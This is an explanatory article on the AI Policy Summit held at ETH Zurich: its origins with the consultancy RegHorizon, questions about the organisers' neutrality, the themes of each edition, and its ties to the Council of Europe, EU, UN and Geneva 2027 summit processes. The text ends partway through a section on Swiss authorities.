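# The AI Policy Summit in Zurich

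## What is the AI Policy Summit, and who runs it?

The AI Policy Summit is a yearly conference on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence and how companies and public bodies should govern their own use of it. It takes place at ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. The university's Center for Law & Economics organises it with RegHorizon, a small Swiss company that sells policy advice and training. From 2023 to 2025, the summit ran for a Friday and half a Saturday, with speeches and panels for in-person and online audiences, followed by workshops and round tables for in-person attendees only.

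The summit adopts no binding text and negotiates no text of any kind. Its written output is a summary that participants do not sign. After the 2025 edition, for example, the organisers published a "Flash Report", which RegHorizon's *AI Policy Summit 2025* (2025) describes as nine "critical learnings" for AI governance.

The organisers call the format "multi-stakeholder", a term common in internet governance for a process in which governments, companies, academics and civil society all take part. RegHorizon describes the aim as "an unbiased platform for a timely multi-stakeholder discussion". For example, the programme in RegHorizon's *AI Policy Summit 2022* (2022) includes a panel on democratic values and fundamental rights with a Swiss ambassador, IBM's head of EU affairs, an analyst from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries that also collects data on AI policy), the president of a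 digital rights centre in Washington, and the head of policy at AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group critical of automated decisions.

### Other summits with similar names

A separate series of intergovernmental AI summits began in November 2023, when Britain invited governments to Bletchley Park. One state hosts each summit, other states send delegations, and the delegations usually try to agree on a declaration. These declarations are not legally binding, so the summits differ from Zurich less in legal force than in who attends and whom they represent. A minister at Bletchley Park could commit a government to agreed wording, while an official on a Zurich panel explains a position and takes questions.

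The Zurich summit has some links to the intergovernmental AI summits. *AI Policy Summit 2023*, by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW, 2023), reports that a Cambridge speaker at the Zurich event discussed the British summit two days after it took place. Switzerland will host an edition of the intergovernmental series in Geneva in 2027, and RegHorizon (2026) advertises the seventh AI Policy Summit as a "Pre-Event" for it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that corporate leaders now take part in the intergovernmental meetings alongside governments.

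The AI Policy Summit is easy to confuse with the AI+X Summit, a one-day technology event in the same city. The ETH AI Center, a different part of the university, hosts the AI+X Summit with two other Zurich universities. ZHAW's *AI+X Summit* (2026) cites around 2,000 participants and more than 50 exhibitors, at a venue in Zürich-Oerlikon on 1 October 2026, the day after the policy summit was due to close. Greater Zurich Area's *AI + X Summit 2026* (2026) lists keynotes, demonstrations and workshops on applied AI. Both events are part of the Zurich AI Festival, and their promoters call each a "flagship". They shared a programme in 2022, when the policy summit ran its one day with a live audience in collaboration with AI+X.

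The Albert Einstein School of Public Policy, also at ETH, and the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 states, announced a third Zurich event for 7 September 2026, an AI Governance Forum. The venue is the lecture hall that the AI Policy Summit used in earlier years. The Council of Europe's *Trustworthy AI for Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law* (2026) presents the forum as a new platform for dialogue across research, policy and society, which is very close to what the AI Policy Summit offers. Neither RegHorizon nor the Center for Law & Economics appears in the forum's programme.

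### When did it begin?

The organisers say on their recent pages that RegHorizon and the Center "set up" the summit in 2019, but the first conference took place in November 2020. RegHorizon's *AI Policy Summit* describes the event as "running since 2020", and the numbering only works from that year, since 2026 is the seventh edition. The partnership dates from 2019, according to the organisers, though RegHorizon gives no detail of what the two partners did together that year.

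The first public step was an afternoon track on AI and governance, which RegHorizon ran on 29 January 2020 at the Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference at EPFL, ETH's sister institute in Lausanne. Applied Machine Learning Days (2020) lists RegHorizon's founders, Ayisha Piotti and Sanja Fabrio, as the track's co-organisers. One of the two panels covered the worries that AI raised for society and business, and the other covered what regulation could do about them. Speakers came from IBM, Nestlé, LEGO, the fund manager Fidelity, Malta's digital innovation authority and the Swiss communications office. Another speaker worked at ETH, but in a health ethics laboratory, not in the Center for Law & Economics. RegHorizon also asked companies to fill in a five-minute questionnaire about the AI policy problems they faced.

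RegHorizon's *AI & Governance Track* (2020) then announced a follow-up, saying that the track had launched the debate and that the company was now organising "its AI Governance Conference" for November. Before the conference, a one-hour online workshop subtitled "The business perspective" took place on 24 June at the WSIS Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on the information society. A policy specialist from the European Parliament reviewed developments in Europe, and the heads of two Swiss firms, one in remote patient monitoring and one in digital farming, gave their views on these. The session page, *AI Governance* (2020) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, includes a biography of Piotti that mentions joint projects with both ETH and EPFL, an early sign of the ETH connection.

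The first conference took place online on 16 and 17 November 2020, under the name AI Policy Conference, with five panels and two evening sessions of academic papers. According to RegHorizon (2020), Piotti and Fabrio opened it together with Elliott Ash of ETH, and ETH hosted the paper sessions. Four of the outside speakers had already appeared at the January track or the June workshop, and the founder of the Applied Machine Learning Days was on a panel.

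The summit looks more like a consultancy's event series that took on a university partner than an academic conference that hired an organiser. The 2019 founding date is a year too early, though it may well be when the consultancy and the university first talked.

### The Center for Law & Economics

The Center studies law using economics and, increasingly, computer science. It lists its topics as law and AI, the economic analysis of law and algorithms, intellectual property, algorithmic fairness (whether automated decisions treat groups of people equally) and contract design. It has three professorships, an "AI Policy Director", postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students.

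Elliott Ash is the Center's most visible representative at the summit. Ash holds the chair of Law, Economics, and Data Science and, according to Stanford Law School's *Elliott Ash*, has a doctorate in economics and a law degree from Columbia University. Ash is also a scientific lead in the Swiss AI Initiative, a national research effort, and founded a venture called Tracelaw. Ash opened the first conference and every edition from 2022 to 2025, and led the Saturday session for the whole audience from 2023 to 2025.

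The other two professors have been less prominent at the summit. Alexander Stremitzer, professor of law, economics and business, gave opening remarks in 2022. Stefan Bechtold is professor of intellectual property and, according to ProMarket's *Stefan Bechtold*, ETH's associate vice president for IP policy. He is not listed as a speaker in 2020 or from 2022 to 2025, though some of his research is closely related to the summit's subject. With Filippo Lancieri and Laura Edelson, he has written about fragmentation and "capture" in AI regulation. Capture occurs when an industry comes to steer the rules meant for it. Lancieri, then at the Center, moderated a summit panel in 2022.

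The Center more usually holds academic conferences. In 2026, for example, Bechtold and Christoph Engel organised one on markets for regulation, where economists and lawyers presented research on antitrust, climate economics and bank regulation. It was part of a seminar series that Study Center Gerzensee's *Conference on Markets for Regulation* (2026) traces back to 1982. The AI Policy Summit also held paper sessions in 2020 and had an associated academic workshop in 2022, but most of its programme consists of conversations between officials, executives and campaigners.

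### RegHorizon

RegHorizon is a limited liability company in St-Sulpice, near Lausanne. OnlineInfo.ch's *RegHorizon Sàrl* (2026), which republishes Swiss commercial register data, lists its capital as 20,000 francs, the legal minimum for this type of company. The summary of its stated purpose includes events, consultancy, coaching, teaching and training, in particular conferences and courses for individuals, schools and companies, but does not mention research.

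Both founders had worked in business. Fabrio had spent 25 years in general management and public affairs, across multinationals, start-ups and academia. Piotti studied economics at the London School of Economics and took a master's at the Fletcher School. She then worked for the United Nations and for a large multinational, where she was senior director of business development and corporate affairs, according to Applied Machine Learning Days' *Ayisha Piotti* (2024). Fabrio helped to open both days of the 2020 conference. RegHorizon's *Our Diverse Expert Community* now lists Piotti as the only managing partner, and later biographies credit her alone with creating the company and the summit.

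RegHorizon offers strategy and risk management, executive training, "collaborative policy-making", and events and communication. Its web pages show partners, speakers and admirers but no clients, so it is hard to establish who pays for these services. The nearest thing to a record of its work is a page of talks, courses and articles going back to 2020. It includes a presentation to the Swiss federal judiciary, a workshop for the International Committee of the Red Cross, a free AI course that RegHorizon supported alongside Google and Amazon, and an appearance at a London event of Eightfold AI, an American company that sells AI for recruitment. The page does not indicate which of these were paid work.

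Descriptions of RegHorizon have changed over time. In 2020 the ITU page called it a "consulting firm". RegHorizon's own summit pages from 2022 to 2024, including *AI Policy Summit 2024* (2024), called it a "strategy organization that helps you manage your risks". In 2025 and 2026 the description became "AI governance think tank". The Council of Europe (2025), reporting on the sixth edition, still called it "a strategy advisory company", and RegHorizon's current home page uses both labels within a few lines of each other. The difference matters a little because people expect a think tank to publish research and argue for policies, and a consultancy to serve whoever hires it. Nothing in the company's list of services suggests that the business changed along with the label, and the register entry of May 2026 still describes a consultancy that runs events.

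### Piotti's two posts

Piotti holds posts at both partners, ETH Zurich and RegHorizon. The 2020 conference programme listed only the RegHorizon post. By October 2022 Piotti was "Director AI Policy ETH Zurich" as well as managing partner of RegHorizon, and from 2024 the summit pages give the ETH title as Head of the AI Policy Summit. Piotti's (2025) statement to a United Nations commission on science and technology lists both the newer ETH title and the RegHorizon one.

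Piotti's two titles do not always appear together. In May 2023 Piotti argued in *How should AI be used in the justice system?* that judges must stay in control of AI tools. The author note listed only the ETH post, but RegHorizon promoted the article with both titles. ETH Zurich's *AI Policy Summit 2025* (2025), the page where people registered and paid, does not mention RegHorizon in its text, and the engineering academy's account of the 2023 summit calls it the "ETH AI Policy Summit". Someone who learned of the summit from either source would take it for a university conference.

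Neither the registration page nor RegHorizon's descriptions of the partnership include its terms, such as who pays the costs, who keeps the income, and who makes the final decision on speakers. It is also unclear whether ETH pays Piotti for the role there.

The Center gets an audience of regulators and executives that few law and economics seminars attract, and it cites the summit as its example of an international conference when describing itself. RegHorizon gets the use of a famous university's name and lecture hall, and a reason to write to ministers. Its "expert community" page mostly lists people who have spoken at the summit, including members of the European Parliament who worked on the EU AI Act and all three of the Center's professors. On the 2022 summit page, "optimize your stakeholder outreach" appeared both as a benefit of attending and, further down, as a consulting service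 offered by RegHorizon. So the summit is also marketing for the company, which isn't improper but isn't what "unbiased platform" suggests.

If "unbiased" means that the organisers let opposing sides speak, the programmes support the claim fairly well. Piotti does have ties to one speaker's company, Eightfold AI, and spoke at its event in June 2023. RegHorizon's *AI Policy Summit 2023* (2023) lists the company's co-founder, Ashutosh Garg, on that November's panel about the future of work, along with the chair of the US agency that polices discrimination in hiring. Piotti's current biography, RegHorizon's *Ayisha Piotti*, lists a seat on Eightfold's ethics council but gives no start date. But the panel also included AlgorithmWatch and Sandra Wachter, an Oxford scholar known for work on discrimination by algorithms, so Garg was unlikely to go unchallenged.

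Piotti's published positions also differ from a plain industry line. The 2023 article approved of strict EU rules for AI in courts. The UN statement suggested that governments require companies to take part in red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. But it also called for subsidised help for start-ups and for new rules to build on existing law.

The claim to be "unbiased" fails for RegHorizon if it means having no stake in the matter, because RegHorizon's business depends on organisations wanting help with AI rules. This gives it an interest in regulation being important and complicated, more than in regulation being strict or lax. Outsiders cannot check whether any client has ever influenced a panel, because the clients are unnamed. RegHorizon's home page carries praise from eight people, some of it calling the summit "neutral", but all eight have spoken at the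 event, so their praise doesn't settle the question.

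## What has the summit discussed since 2020?

The early editions dealt mostly with what rules AI should have. By 2025 the organisers were more worried about how governments would carry out the rules. The format also changed, from an online conference with academic papers to a day-and-a-half event in Zurich with no papers.

| Dates | Format | Main themes | Speakers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 Nov 2020 | Online | Privacy, health care, harmonised rules | Joanna Bryson (Hertie School), Eva Kaili (European Parliament) |
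| 14–15 Sept 2021 | Online | Soft law, under-represented groups | Keith Sonderling (US employment equality agency), Paul Nemitz (European Commission) |
| 10–13 Oct 2022 | Three days online, one hybrid | Courts, work, democracy | Isabela Ferrari (Brazilian judge), Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez (Future of Life Institute) |
| 3–4 Nov 2023 | Broadcast day, in-person half-day | Generative AI; Chinese, Japanese and British approaches | Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences), Gary Marcus (NYU), Gabriela Ramos (UNESCO) |
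| 1–2 Nov 2024 | Broadcast day, in-person half-day | Energy, standards, sovereign AI | Amandeep Singh Gill (United Nations), Elham Tabassi (US standards institute NIST) |
| 3–4 Oct 2025 | Broadcast day, in-person half-day | Digital resilience, US and European policy, AI agents | Dean Ball (former White House adviser), Kilian Gross (European Commission) |
| 29–30 Sept 2026 (as announced) | Two days | Competitiveness, digital transition, priorities for Geneva 2027 | None named with the themes |

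### Fewer papers, shorter panels

In 2022 RegHorizon held seven panels over four days, each scheduled for between 85 minutes and two hours. From 2023 the panels had to fit into a single Friday. RegHorizon's *The 6th AI Policy Summit concluded successfully in 2025!* (2025) lists a 40-minute panel on global coordination of AI policy with seven speakers. That is less than six minutes each, which is hardly enough time to do more than state a position.

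The academic papers had more time. RegHorizon's *2nd AI Policy Conference* (2021) lists nine of them, at half an hour each, in a "doctrinal" track for legal argument and an "empirical" track for data. For example, Ben Green of the University of Michigan spoke on the limits of human oversight, and two ETH researchers spoke on how to check whether websites' marketing emails comply with EU data protection law. In 2022 the papers moved to a separate workshop on AI and economics, the day after the main event. The agendas from 2023 to 2025 have no paper sessions, though many academics still sit on panels.

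A segment called "Swiss Highlights", which began in 2022, gives local companies, universities and authorities a short slot to present their work. Raphael von Thiessen took part in every edition from 2022 to 2025. He runs the canton of Zurich's regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI projects and learning how rules apply to them. The sandbox had completed five projects in three years by the 2024 summit, according to RegHorizon.

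### From general rules to courts and workplaces

The 2020 panels covered innovation, privacy, health care, business risk and "geo-harmonization", RegHorizon's term for making different countries' rules alike. Multinational companies had an obvious interest in harmonization. RegHorizon's 2021 page quotes a member of the panel, David Campos Pavon of Nestlé, as wanting one standard for all the company's markets and warning that more complex regulation would limit innovation.

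The European Commission had proposed the EU AI Act before the second conference in September 2021, so participants had a draft to discuss. One panel covered how to bring young people, civil society and the Global South into the debate. Another covered "soft law", meaning standards, codes and guidelines without the force of law. Its question was how such rules could make AI governance more effective and credible, which assumes that they can.

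According to the Council of Europe, its adviser Aleksandr Tiulkanov told another panel about frameworks that developers can use to reduce bias and about the risk of "AI fairwashing", which presumably means advertising a system as fair without making it so. Voluntary rules are especially open to this because often nobody has to check such claims.

The 2022 summit turned to areas where AI already affected people. A session with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, included judges from India, the United States, Brazil and Egypt. Another panel discussed AI in recruitment and personnel management. Nicolas Zahn (2022), who presented a Swiss foundation's work at the summit, reported that this panel wanted a faster debate because employers were using AI in more and more of their personnel work. But it also wanted better definitions before anyone regulated.

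Zahn's account of a second panel, on cooperation between regions, describes a sharper disagreement. European governments wanted to regulate AI's side effects, while African countries were more interested in using AI to skip stages of economic development and would deal with the problems later. That's a broad claim about a continent, and only one panelist came from an African country: Golestan Radwan, formerly of Egypt's communications ministry.

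Work has been the most constant subject. A commissioner or the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which polices discrimination in hiring, spoke at every edition from 2021 to 2024. In 2025 the serving American official on the programme came from the Department of Labor's employment and training branch. One speaker is weak evidence of a change in focus, but the organisers' summary that year also discussed work in terms of "economic disruption and workforce transition" and did not mention discrimination in hiring.

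### How should a law define AI?

The fourth summit took place eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its first panel included Paul Nemitz of the European Commission and speakers from China, Japan, Britain and the Swiss foreign ministry. The fullest account comes from the academy SATW, which reported arguments made at the summit. One of SATW's programme managers often speaks there, so the academy is not entirely an outside source.

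A law on AI needs some way to settle what counts as AI, because that determines who has duties under it. SATW describes three approaches. Legislators can avoid a definition, write a loose one and leave the courts to clarify it, or write what SATW calls a "total" definition. SATW places the EU AI Act in the second group. It concludes that ChatGPT proved the third approach right, because regulators had paid little attention to generative AI before the chatbot appeared.

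Whether this follows depends on what "total" means, which SATW does not explain. If it means a complete list of techniques and uses, ChatGPT counts against the argument, because a list written in 2021 would probably have missed what mattered most in 2023. If it means a definition broad enough to cover any AI system, the argument works better, since the law would have covered chatbots from the start. But such a definition might also cover a lot of ordinary software, and legislators would then need a second test to decide which systems deserve attention.

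Nemitz traced the dispute to a difference between engineers and lawyers, which SATW reports as the underlying cause. Engineers need exact definitions because they write code for computers, which follow instructions without understanding them. Lawyers write for people, who can think for themselves. Nemitz wanted the two groups to talk more. The difference is also a fair defence of the loose definition, because a judge, unlike a computer program, can apply a general phrase to a system that nobody foresaw. SATW doesn't draw that conclusion.

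The weak point is timing, because a company must decide whether the law covers its product before selling it, and a court may take years to rule on the question.

Nemitz also argued that AI was important enough to need its own binding law. Gabriela Ramos, then an assistant director-general of UNESCO, said that the discussion should not focus only on regulation and that extensive rules should not hold back innovation. She said governments should also use incentives, investment and subsidies to steer AI towards good uses. This is compatible with having a law, but Ramos and Nemitz disagreed about how much a law could achieve alone.

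Hiroki Habuka, a Japanese law professor, went further and said that Japan also considered the risks of not using AI. This is a good point, because people harmed by a bad system can complain, while patients who never receive a better diagnosis don't know what they missed. But it can also be used to justify almost anything, since the benefits of an unused system are easy to exaggerate. As a remedy, Habuka said, Japan aimed to turn its systems of governance into "agile" processes with many kinds of participants, which would presumably let regulators correct rules that proved too strict or too lax.

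Roger Dubach, an ambassador at the Swiss foreign ministry, recalled that in 2019 a government working group had found existing Swiss law solid enough, with attention needed only in the 17 sectors it had analysed. Opinion moved quickly, and four years later other jurisdictions were discussing "horizontal" laws, which apply to AI across all sectors. Dubach said that dealing with several of these laws at once was a big challenge for a small country.

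### Standards, energy and sovereign AI

The problem of definitions came up again in 2024, in a discussion of technical standards. Zheng reports in *Navigating AI Standards* that Bilel Jamoussi of ITU told a panel that the first step in a new field is often a glossary, followed by guidelines and detailed specifications. An audience member asked whether the standards of ISO, the international standards organisation, were too loose to guarantee that companies following them obeyed the law. Cindy Parokkil of ISO replied that where a regulator refers to a standard, a company that meets the standard complies with the regulation, and that the looseness lets organisations adapt the standard to their own situation. This answers the question only where a regulator has adopted the standard, since elsewhere a company could meet it and still break the law.

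Checking compliance with AI standards is also a problem. In *The future of AI is looking bright at the AI Policy Summit*, Wang (2024) counted more than 150 AI standards under development, but noted that accredited auditors were still scarce for ISO 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Roy Wang is the chief legal officer of Eightfold AI, the company with ties to Piotti, and his article also attacks "fear-based approaches" and over-regulation. His remark about auditors doesn't particularly help the industry, so it is probably the more reliable part of the article.

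On energy, the panellists agreed early that AI could both reduce and worsen climate risks, but they differed on what to do. Zheng's *Harmonizing the Dual Role of AI in Climate with Global Standards* reports that Saifur Rahman of the engineers' association IEEE rejected simply adding more power for more AI. Erica Moret of Microsoft wanted more efficient data centres and models, and urged humility about the answers. Manuel Kugler of SATW thought that the necessary technology already existed, and wanted data centre operators to be accountable for their effects. Both of Zheng's articles present standards as a large part of the solution. They appeared on a website of ITU, which was a partner of the summit that year.

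Sovereign AI, AI capability that a state or region controls without depending on foreign technology companies, was also a new topic in 2024. According to the abstract of a closed workshop, a country could build everything itself, share the work with its neighbours, or start from open-source models, all of them expensive options.

A year later the tone was more urgent. Digital Watch's *[Panel Discussion] Policy in a Decentralised World* (2025) summarises a panel on how Europe should respond to American dominance in technology. Its moderator, Alexander Brunner, said that companies such as OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia now made partnerships directly with countries, and described President Trump's policy as forcing other nations to buy American AI. Two of the five panellists worked for American companies, IBM and Palantir. Including them probably broadened the discussion, though they were perhaps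 not the most natural choice for a panel on how to depend less on American companies.

### The nine learnings of 2025

RegHorizon published its "Flash Report" on the 2025 summit in March 2026, five months after the event. The report lists nine learnings in one line each. One of them, "Case Studies from different parts of the world are emerging", would have been true in any year. The more substantive ones are that sovereign AI has become a question of national security and critical infrastructure, and that international instruments are consolidating a legal baseline of rights.

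The first lesson is that three "doctrines" of AI governance are forming, one that prioritizes innovation, one legitimacy and one enforcement. RegHorizon's list doesn't link them to countries, but the speakers suggest who might represent each. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, might represent innovation, the Council of Europe, with its human rights treaty, legitimacy, and Kilian Gross of the European Commission's AI Office, enforcement.

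This is a useful description of what each emphasizes, but the three are not mutually exclusive. The EU would say that its law is both legitimate and good for innovation, and a treaty on rights means little if nobody enforces it. It is also unclear where China belongs, although a law professor from Peking University spoke at the summit.

The second learning is that an "implementation gap" is now the "binding constraint" on AI governance. In economics, a binding constraint is the one that limits the result, so easing any other changes nothing. RegHorizon is therefore claiming that further principles will not help much until governments and companies can carry out the ones they have. According to the ninth learning, the gap lies in institutional capacity (staff, skills and money) and in "lifecycle regulation" (supervising a system from its design through its years of use).

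Some evidence from the summits supports the second learning. Auditors were scarce in 2024, Zurich's sandbox had finished only five projects, and in 2025 officials from France, Kenya and the city of Warsaw joined a panel on building capacity. But if the first learning is right and governments are dividing into three doctrines, they still disagree about what AI governance is for, and better implementation will not resolve that disagreement.

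RegHorizon also has a commercial reason to favor the diagnosis, since it sells help with implementation. *From Principles to Practice*, which RegHorizon wrote after a week of meetings in Geneva in 2026, continues the theme in a section headed "The Gap Is No Longer Principles. It Is Implementation." The diagnosis may still be correct, and many officials with nothing to sell would probably agree with it.

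The third lesson concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. RegHorizon describes a shift from "omnipotent AI to task-specific agents" that requires rethinking privacy and liability. An agent that books travel, for example, needs access to its user's messages and payment details, and if it buys the wrong ticket, the loss could fall on the user, the company offering the agent or the model's developer. The panel on agents was called "Regulation by Design", meaning that engineers should build accountability into the system.

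### Catastrophic risk and frontier models

Very little of the public programme concerns catastrophic risk (harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI) or the safety of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). Neither subject appears in the titles of the 31 panels from 2020 to 2025 or in the workshop abstracts for 2024 and 2025. The closest is Elliott Ash's 2025 session, "What Should AI Value?", which was about where the values behind AI decisions come from and where they should come from. AI alignment researchers study a similar question, but the session's abstract is about decisions in the economy and in government, not systems that escape control.

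The summit did invite people who work on these risks or have spoken about them. In 2022, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, sat on a panel about democratic engagement. Five months later, the institute called for a pause in training the largest models. RegHorizon (2023) lists Yi Zeng, Gary Marcus and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, on two panels called "Building Bridges in AI Policy". Trager returned to moderate sessions on global regulation in 2024 and on European and American policy in 2025.

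Published accounts of the talks barely mention the subject. In 2024 Elham Tabassi of NIST presented twelve risks of generative AI, which, according to Zheng's report, included data privacy and the misuse of chemical, biological and nuclear information. Jessica Montgomery spoke in Zurich about the British AI Safety Summit of 2023, which focused mainly on frontier AI, but SATW recorded her points about whether machines should make art and poetry and about the gap between public concerns and actual uses of AI. In 2025 Hanne Juncher of the Council of Europe named structural discrimination and systemic bias among the most significant risks.

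Speakers may have gone further than these accounts show. RegHorizon keeps the recordings from 2023 onwards in a library for registered members, and in 2024 it held a closed "surprise session" on global AI governance without announcing the subject. Still, a topic that the organisers thought central would have appeared in a title in six years.

The choice of guests partly explains this. Equality agencies, data protection authorities and companies preparing for the EU AI Act mostly deal with harms that existing law recognises, and it is reasonable for a conference to specialise in those. The omission is harder to defend when the conference calls itself a platform for global AI governance.

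### The 2026 programme

In June 2026 RegHorizon's *The AI Policy Summit advances to its seventh edition in 2026!* still described the themes and agenda as "coming soon". By August the British-Swiss Chamber of Commerce's *The AI Policy Summit Returns for Its 7th Edition in 2026!* (2026) listed three themes: policy as a "facilitator" of responsible innovation and competitiveness, policy as a tool for managing the digital transition, and priorities for the intergovernmental AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

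The first theme is quite different from the focus of the 2021 conference, which RegHorizon introduced by complaining that there were no clear global rules. The third theme gave the summit its most obvious opportunity so far to discuss frontier safety, because the Geneva meeting belongs to the series that began at Bletchley Park with that subject.

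## How is the summit connected to the bodies that make AI rules?

Many of the people who write AI rules have spoken at the summit, but few of their institutions have a formal tie to it. The Council of Europe lent its name to the 2025 edition, and the UN agencies UNESCO and ITU have been partners. The European Union appears in the programmes only through its speakers. No known official document adopts a proposal from the summit.

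### The Council of Europe

The summit's closest tie is with the Council of Europe, whose Framework Convention on AI was the first international treaty on the subject. Jan Kleijssen, then the Council's director for the information society, spoke at each of the first three editions. The Council of Europe reports that in 2021 he explained how its mandate differed from the European Commission's and stressed that their work was complementary. This needed explaining because the Commission had recently proposed a detailed law on AI systems while the Council was preparing a treaty on human rights. Another Council official, Peter Kimpian, argued that people would trust new AI systems only if developers and users put rights such as privacy and dignity first.

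The more important link is Thomas Schneider, an ambassador at the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. He chaired the committee that drafted the convention, and he spoke at the summit every year from 2022 to 2025. The committee was still negotiating the text in 2022 and 2023, so people at the summit could put arguments to its chair. By the November 2024 summit, the convention had been open for signature for two months, and little remained to be done except explain it.

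The Council of Europe's convention on AI obliges states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but lets each state decide how to address the risks from other companies. Switzerland signed it in March 2025. The convention enters into force once five signatories, including three Council members, have ratified it, which had not happened by the October 2025 summit.

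Hanne Juncher, the Council of Europe's director of security, integrity and the rule of law, gave an online speech in 2024 and returned in 2025 for a conversation with Ayisha Piotti. According to the Council, she argued for assessing risks over the whole life of a system, with separate assessments for specific sectors and uses. She also wanted assessors to consider cumulative effects. For example, a recruitment filter that wrongly rejects a few good candidates does limited harm at one firm, but far more if most employers in a city use it.

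The Council has a method for such assessments, called HUDERIA. The assessor first looks at what a system does, and where, to decide whether it needs closer study. The assessor then consults the people the system may affect, estimates how serious, widespread, reversible and likely the harms to their rights are, and plans how to reduce them. HUDERIA is guidance, so even a state that ratifies the convention can use another method.

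The Council's report says the 2025 summit was held "under the auspices of the Council of Europe", which usually means that an institution lends an event its name and approval. The report lists the Center for Law & Economics and RegHorizon as the organisers and doesn't mention the Council providing money or helping to choose speakers. The Council is not tied only to this summit, given its part in the AI Governance Forum of September 2026.

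### The European Union

The summit has covered almost every stage of the EU AI Act, usually with a speaker who was working on it at the time.

| Summit | Speaker | Stage of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Dragoş Tudorache, member of the European Parliament | Five months after the Commission's proposal |
| October 2022 | Axel Voss, member of the European Parliament | Parliament and the member states still working out their positions |
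| November 2023 | Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for Parliament | Final negotiations |
| November 2024 | Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of the European committee on AI standards | In force for three months |
| October 2025 | Kilian Gross, deputy director of the Commission's AI Office | Duties applying in stages |

Tudorache later became one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament. RegHorizon also listed him as a confirmed speaker for 2022, but his name does not appear in any session on that year's agenda. Voss discussed the draft with Piotti for 45 minutes, and Eva Kaili, then a vice-president of the Parliament, spoke about its implications the next day.

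Benifei's session was the best timed, because it took place five weeks before the negotiators reached their deal and the audience could question someone who was still bargaining over the text. But RegHorizon's programme scheduled only 20 minutes for his speech and questions combined. The negotiators already had detailed positions from Parliament and 27 governments, and it is hard to see how a question from the audience could have changed their minds.

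Hallensleben's appearance may have given attendees more opportunity to influence the rules. The Act states many duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to European standards. Standards committees draw on volunteers from companies, universities and other organisations, so someone who heard the chair on the panel could have joined the work.

When Gross spoke in 2025, the main question was enforcement, which has remained difficult. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's work on the Act. The organisers' programmes list no role for the AI Office or the Parliament in running the summit, so its connection with the EU depends on whom Piotti and her colleagues can persuade to come.

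### The United Nations

UNESCO first became involved in October 2022, when it collaborated on the online afternoon session about AI in the courts. Two of its staff opened the session. In 2023 RegHorizon and the Center announced a "strategic partnership" with UNESCO but did not publish its terms.

UNESCO has regularly provided speakers for the summit. Gabriela Ramos opened the 2023 event, a UNESCO consultant described approaches to AI regulation around the world in 2024, and a UNESCO specialist moderated a panel on government capacity in 2025. UNESCO's main text on AI, a 2021 recommendation on ethics, is not binding, so the agency depends on persuading and training officials. The summit is a sensible place to do that because many officials attend.

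Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, spoke at the summit in 2023 and 2024. His 2023 appearance came eight days after the Secretary-General announced an advisory body on AI. His 2024 appearance came less than six weeks after UN members agreed on a Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Gill could tell the audience what the UN was about to do, but the UN had already made the main choices in New York.

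According to RegHorizon, ITU was a partner in 2024, and its deputy secretary-general, Tomas Lamanauskas, gave a keynote that year. In 2025 Frederic Werner, who runs strategy for ITU's yearly AI for Good summit in Geneva, welcomed the participants and sat on the panel about global coordination.

### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

The 2023 summit opened on 3 November, the day after the Bletchley Park summit ended. The two events had no formal connection and the timing was probably a coincidence, but it was convenient for a panel on international policy.

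The link with the next intergovernmental summit, the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, is more deliberate. The Swiss government has promised to involve more than governments in the Geneva summit. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) covers a speech that Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, gave at the first of the UN's new dialogues on AI.

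The British-Swiss Chamber of Commerce advertised the 2026 edition in Zurich as "one of the official pre-events" for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. RegHorizon's *AI Policy Summit 2026* uses the shorter label "Pre-Event". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) explains that the scheme behind the label, "Road to Geneva", consists of themed events and consultations before the Geneva summit. Organisers can announce theirs on that summit's website. The page names no individual events, so it can't be used to check the claim about Zurich.

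The claim is plausible because other conferences have the same label. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) advertises a November conference where EPFL's Center for Digital Trust planned to discuss Swiss dependence on American and Chinese AI. It calls the conference "approved as part of the Geneva AI Summit 2027 pre-event programme", which suggests somebody checks the applications. digitalswitzerland (2026), an association that promotes the country's digital economy, also presented its September forum as part of the Road to Geneva.

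The label gives an event publicity and a connection to the government's summit. Neither the federal page nor C4DT's mentions funding, a place at the ministers' meeting or any obligation for the government to use the results. The government does have larger ambitions for such events. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) contains planning papers, mostly from 2025, by the two federal departments in charge. One is a sponsor brochure which promises that findings from panels, round tables and themed events will go directly into the ministers' meeting. The brochure scheduled programme planning with working groups to start in September 2026, so a conference at the end of that month was well timed to contribute.

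Another Zurich event had a stronger mandate. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation concerned with technology and conflict, reports that the Swiss government invited it to organise a 40-participant launch workshop for the Geneva summit at the GenAI Zürich conference in April 2026. Schneider moderated it with Markus Reubi, the foreign ministry's project lead. RegHorizon notes that Piotti took part, so she was present when the consultation began, though not as an organiser.

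### Swiss authorities and the closed second day

Swiss officials are the summit's most regular government guests. The foreign ministry sent an ambassador every year from 2022 to 2025. The Canton of Zurich has been more involved, as a partner in the Zurich AI Festival, which includes the summit, and as the organiser of one of its workshops.

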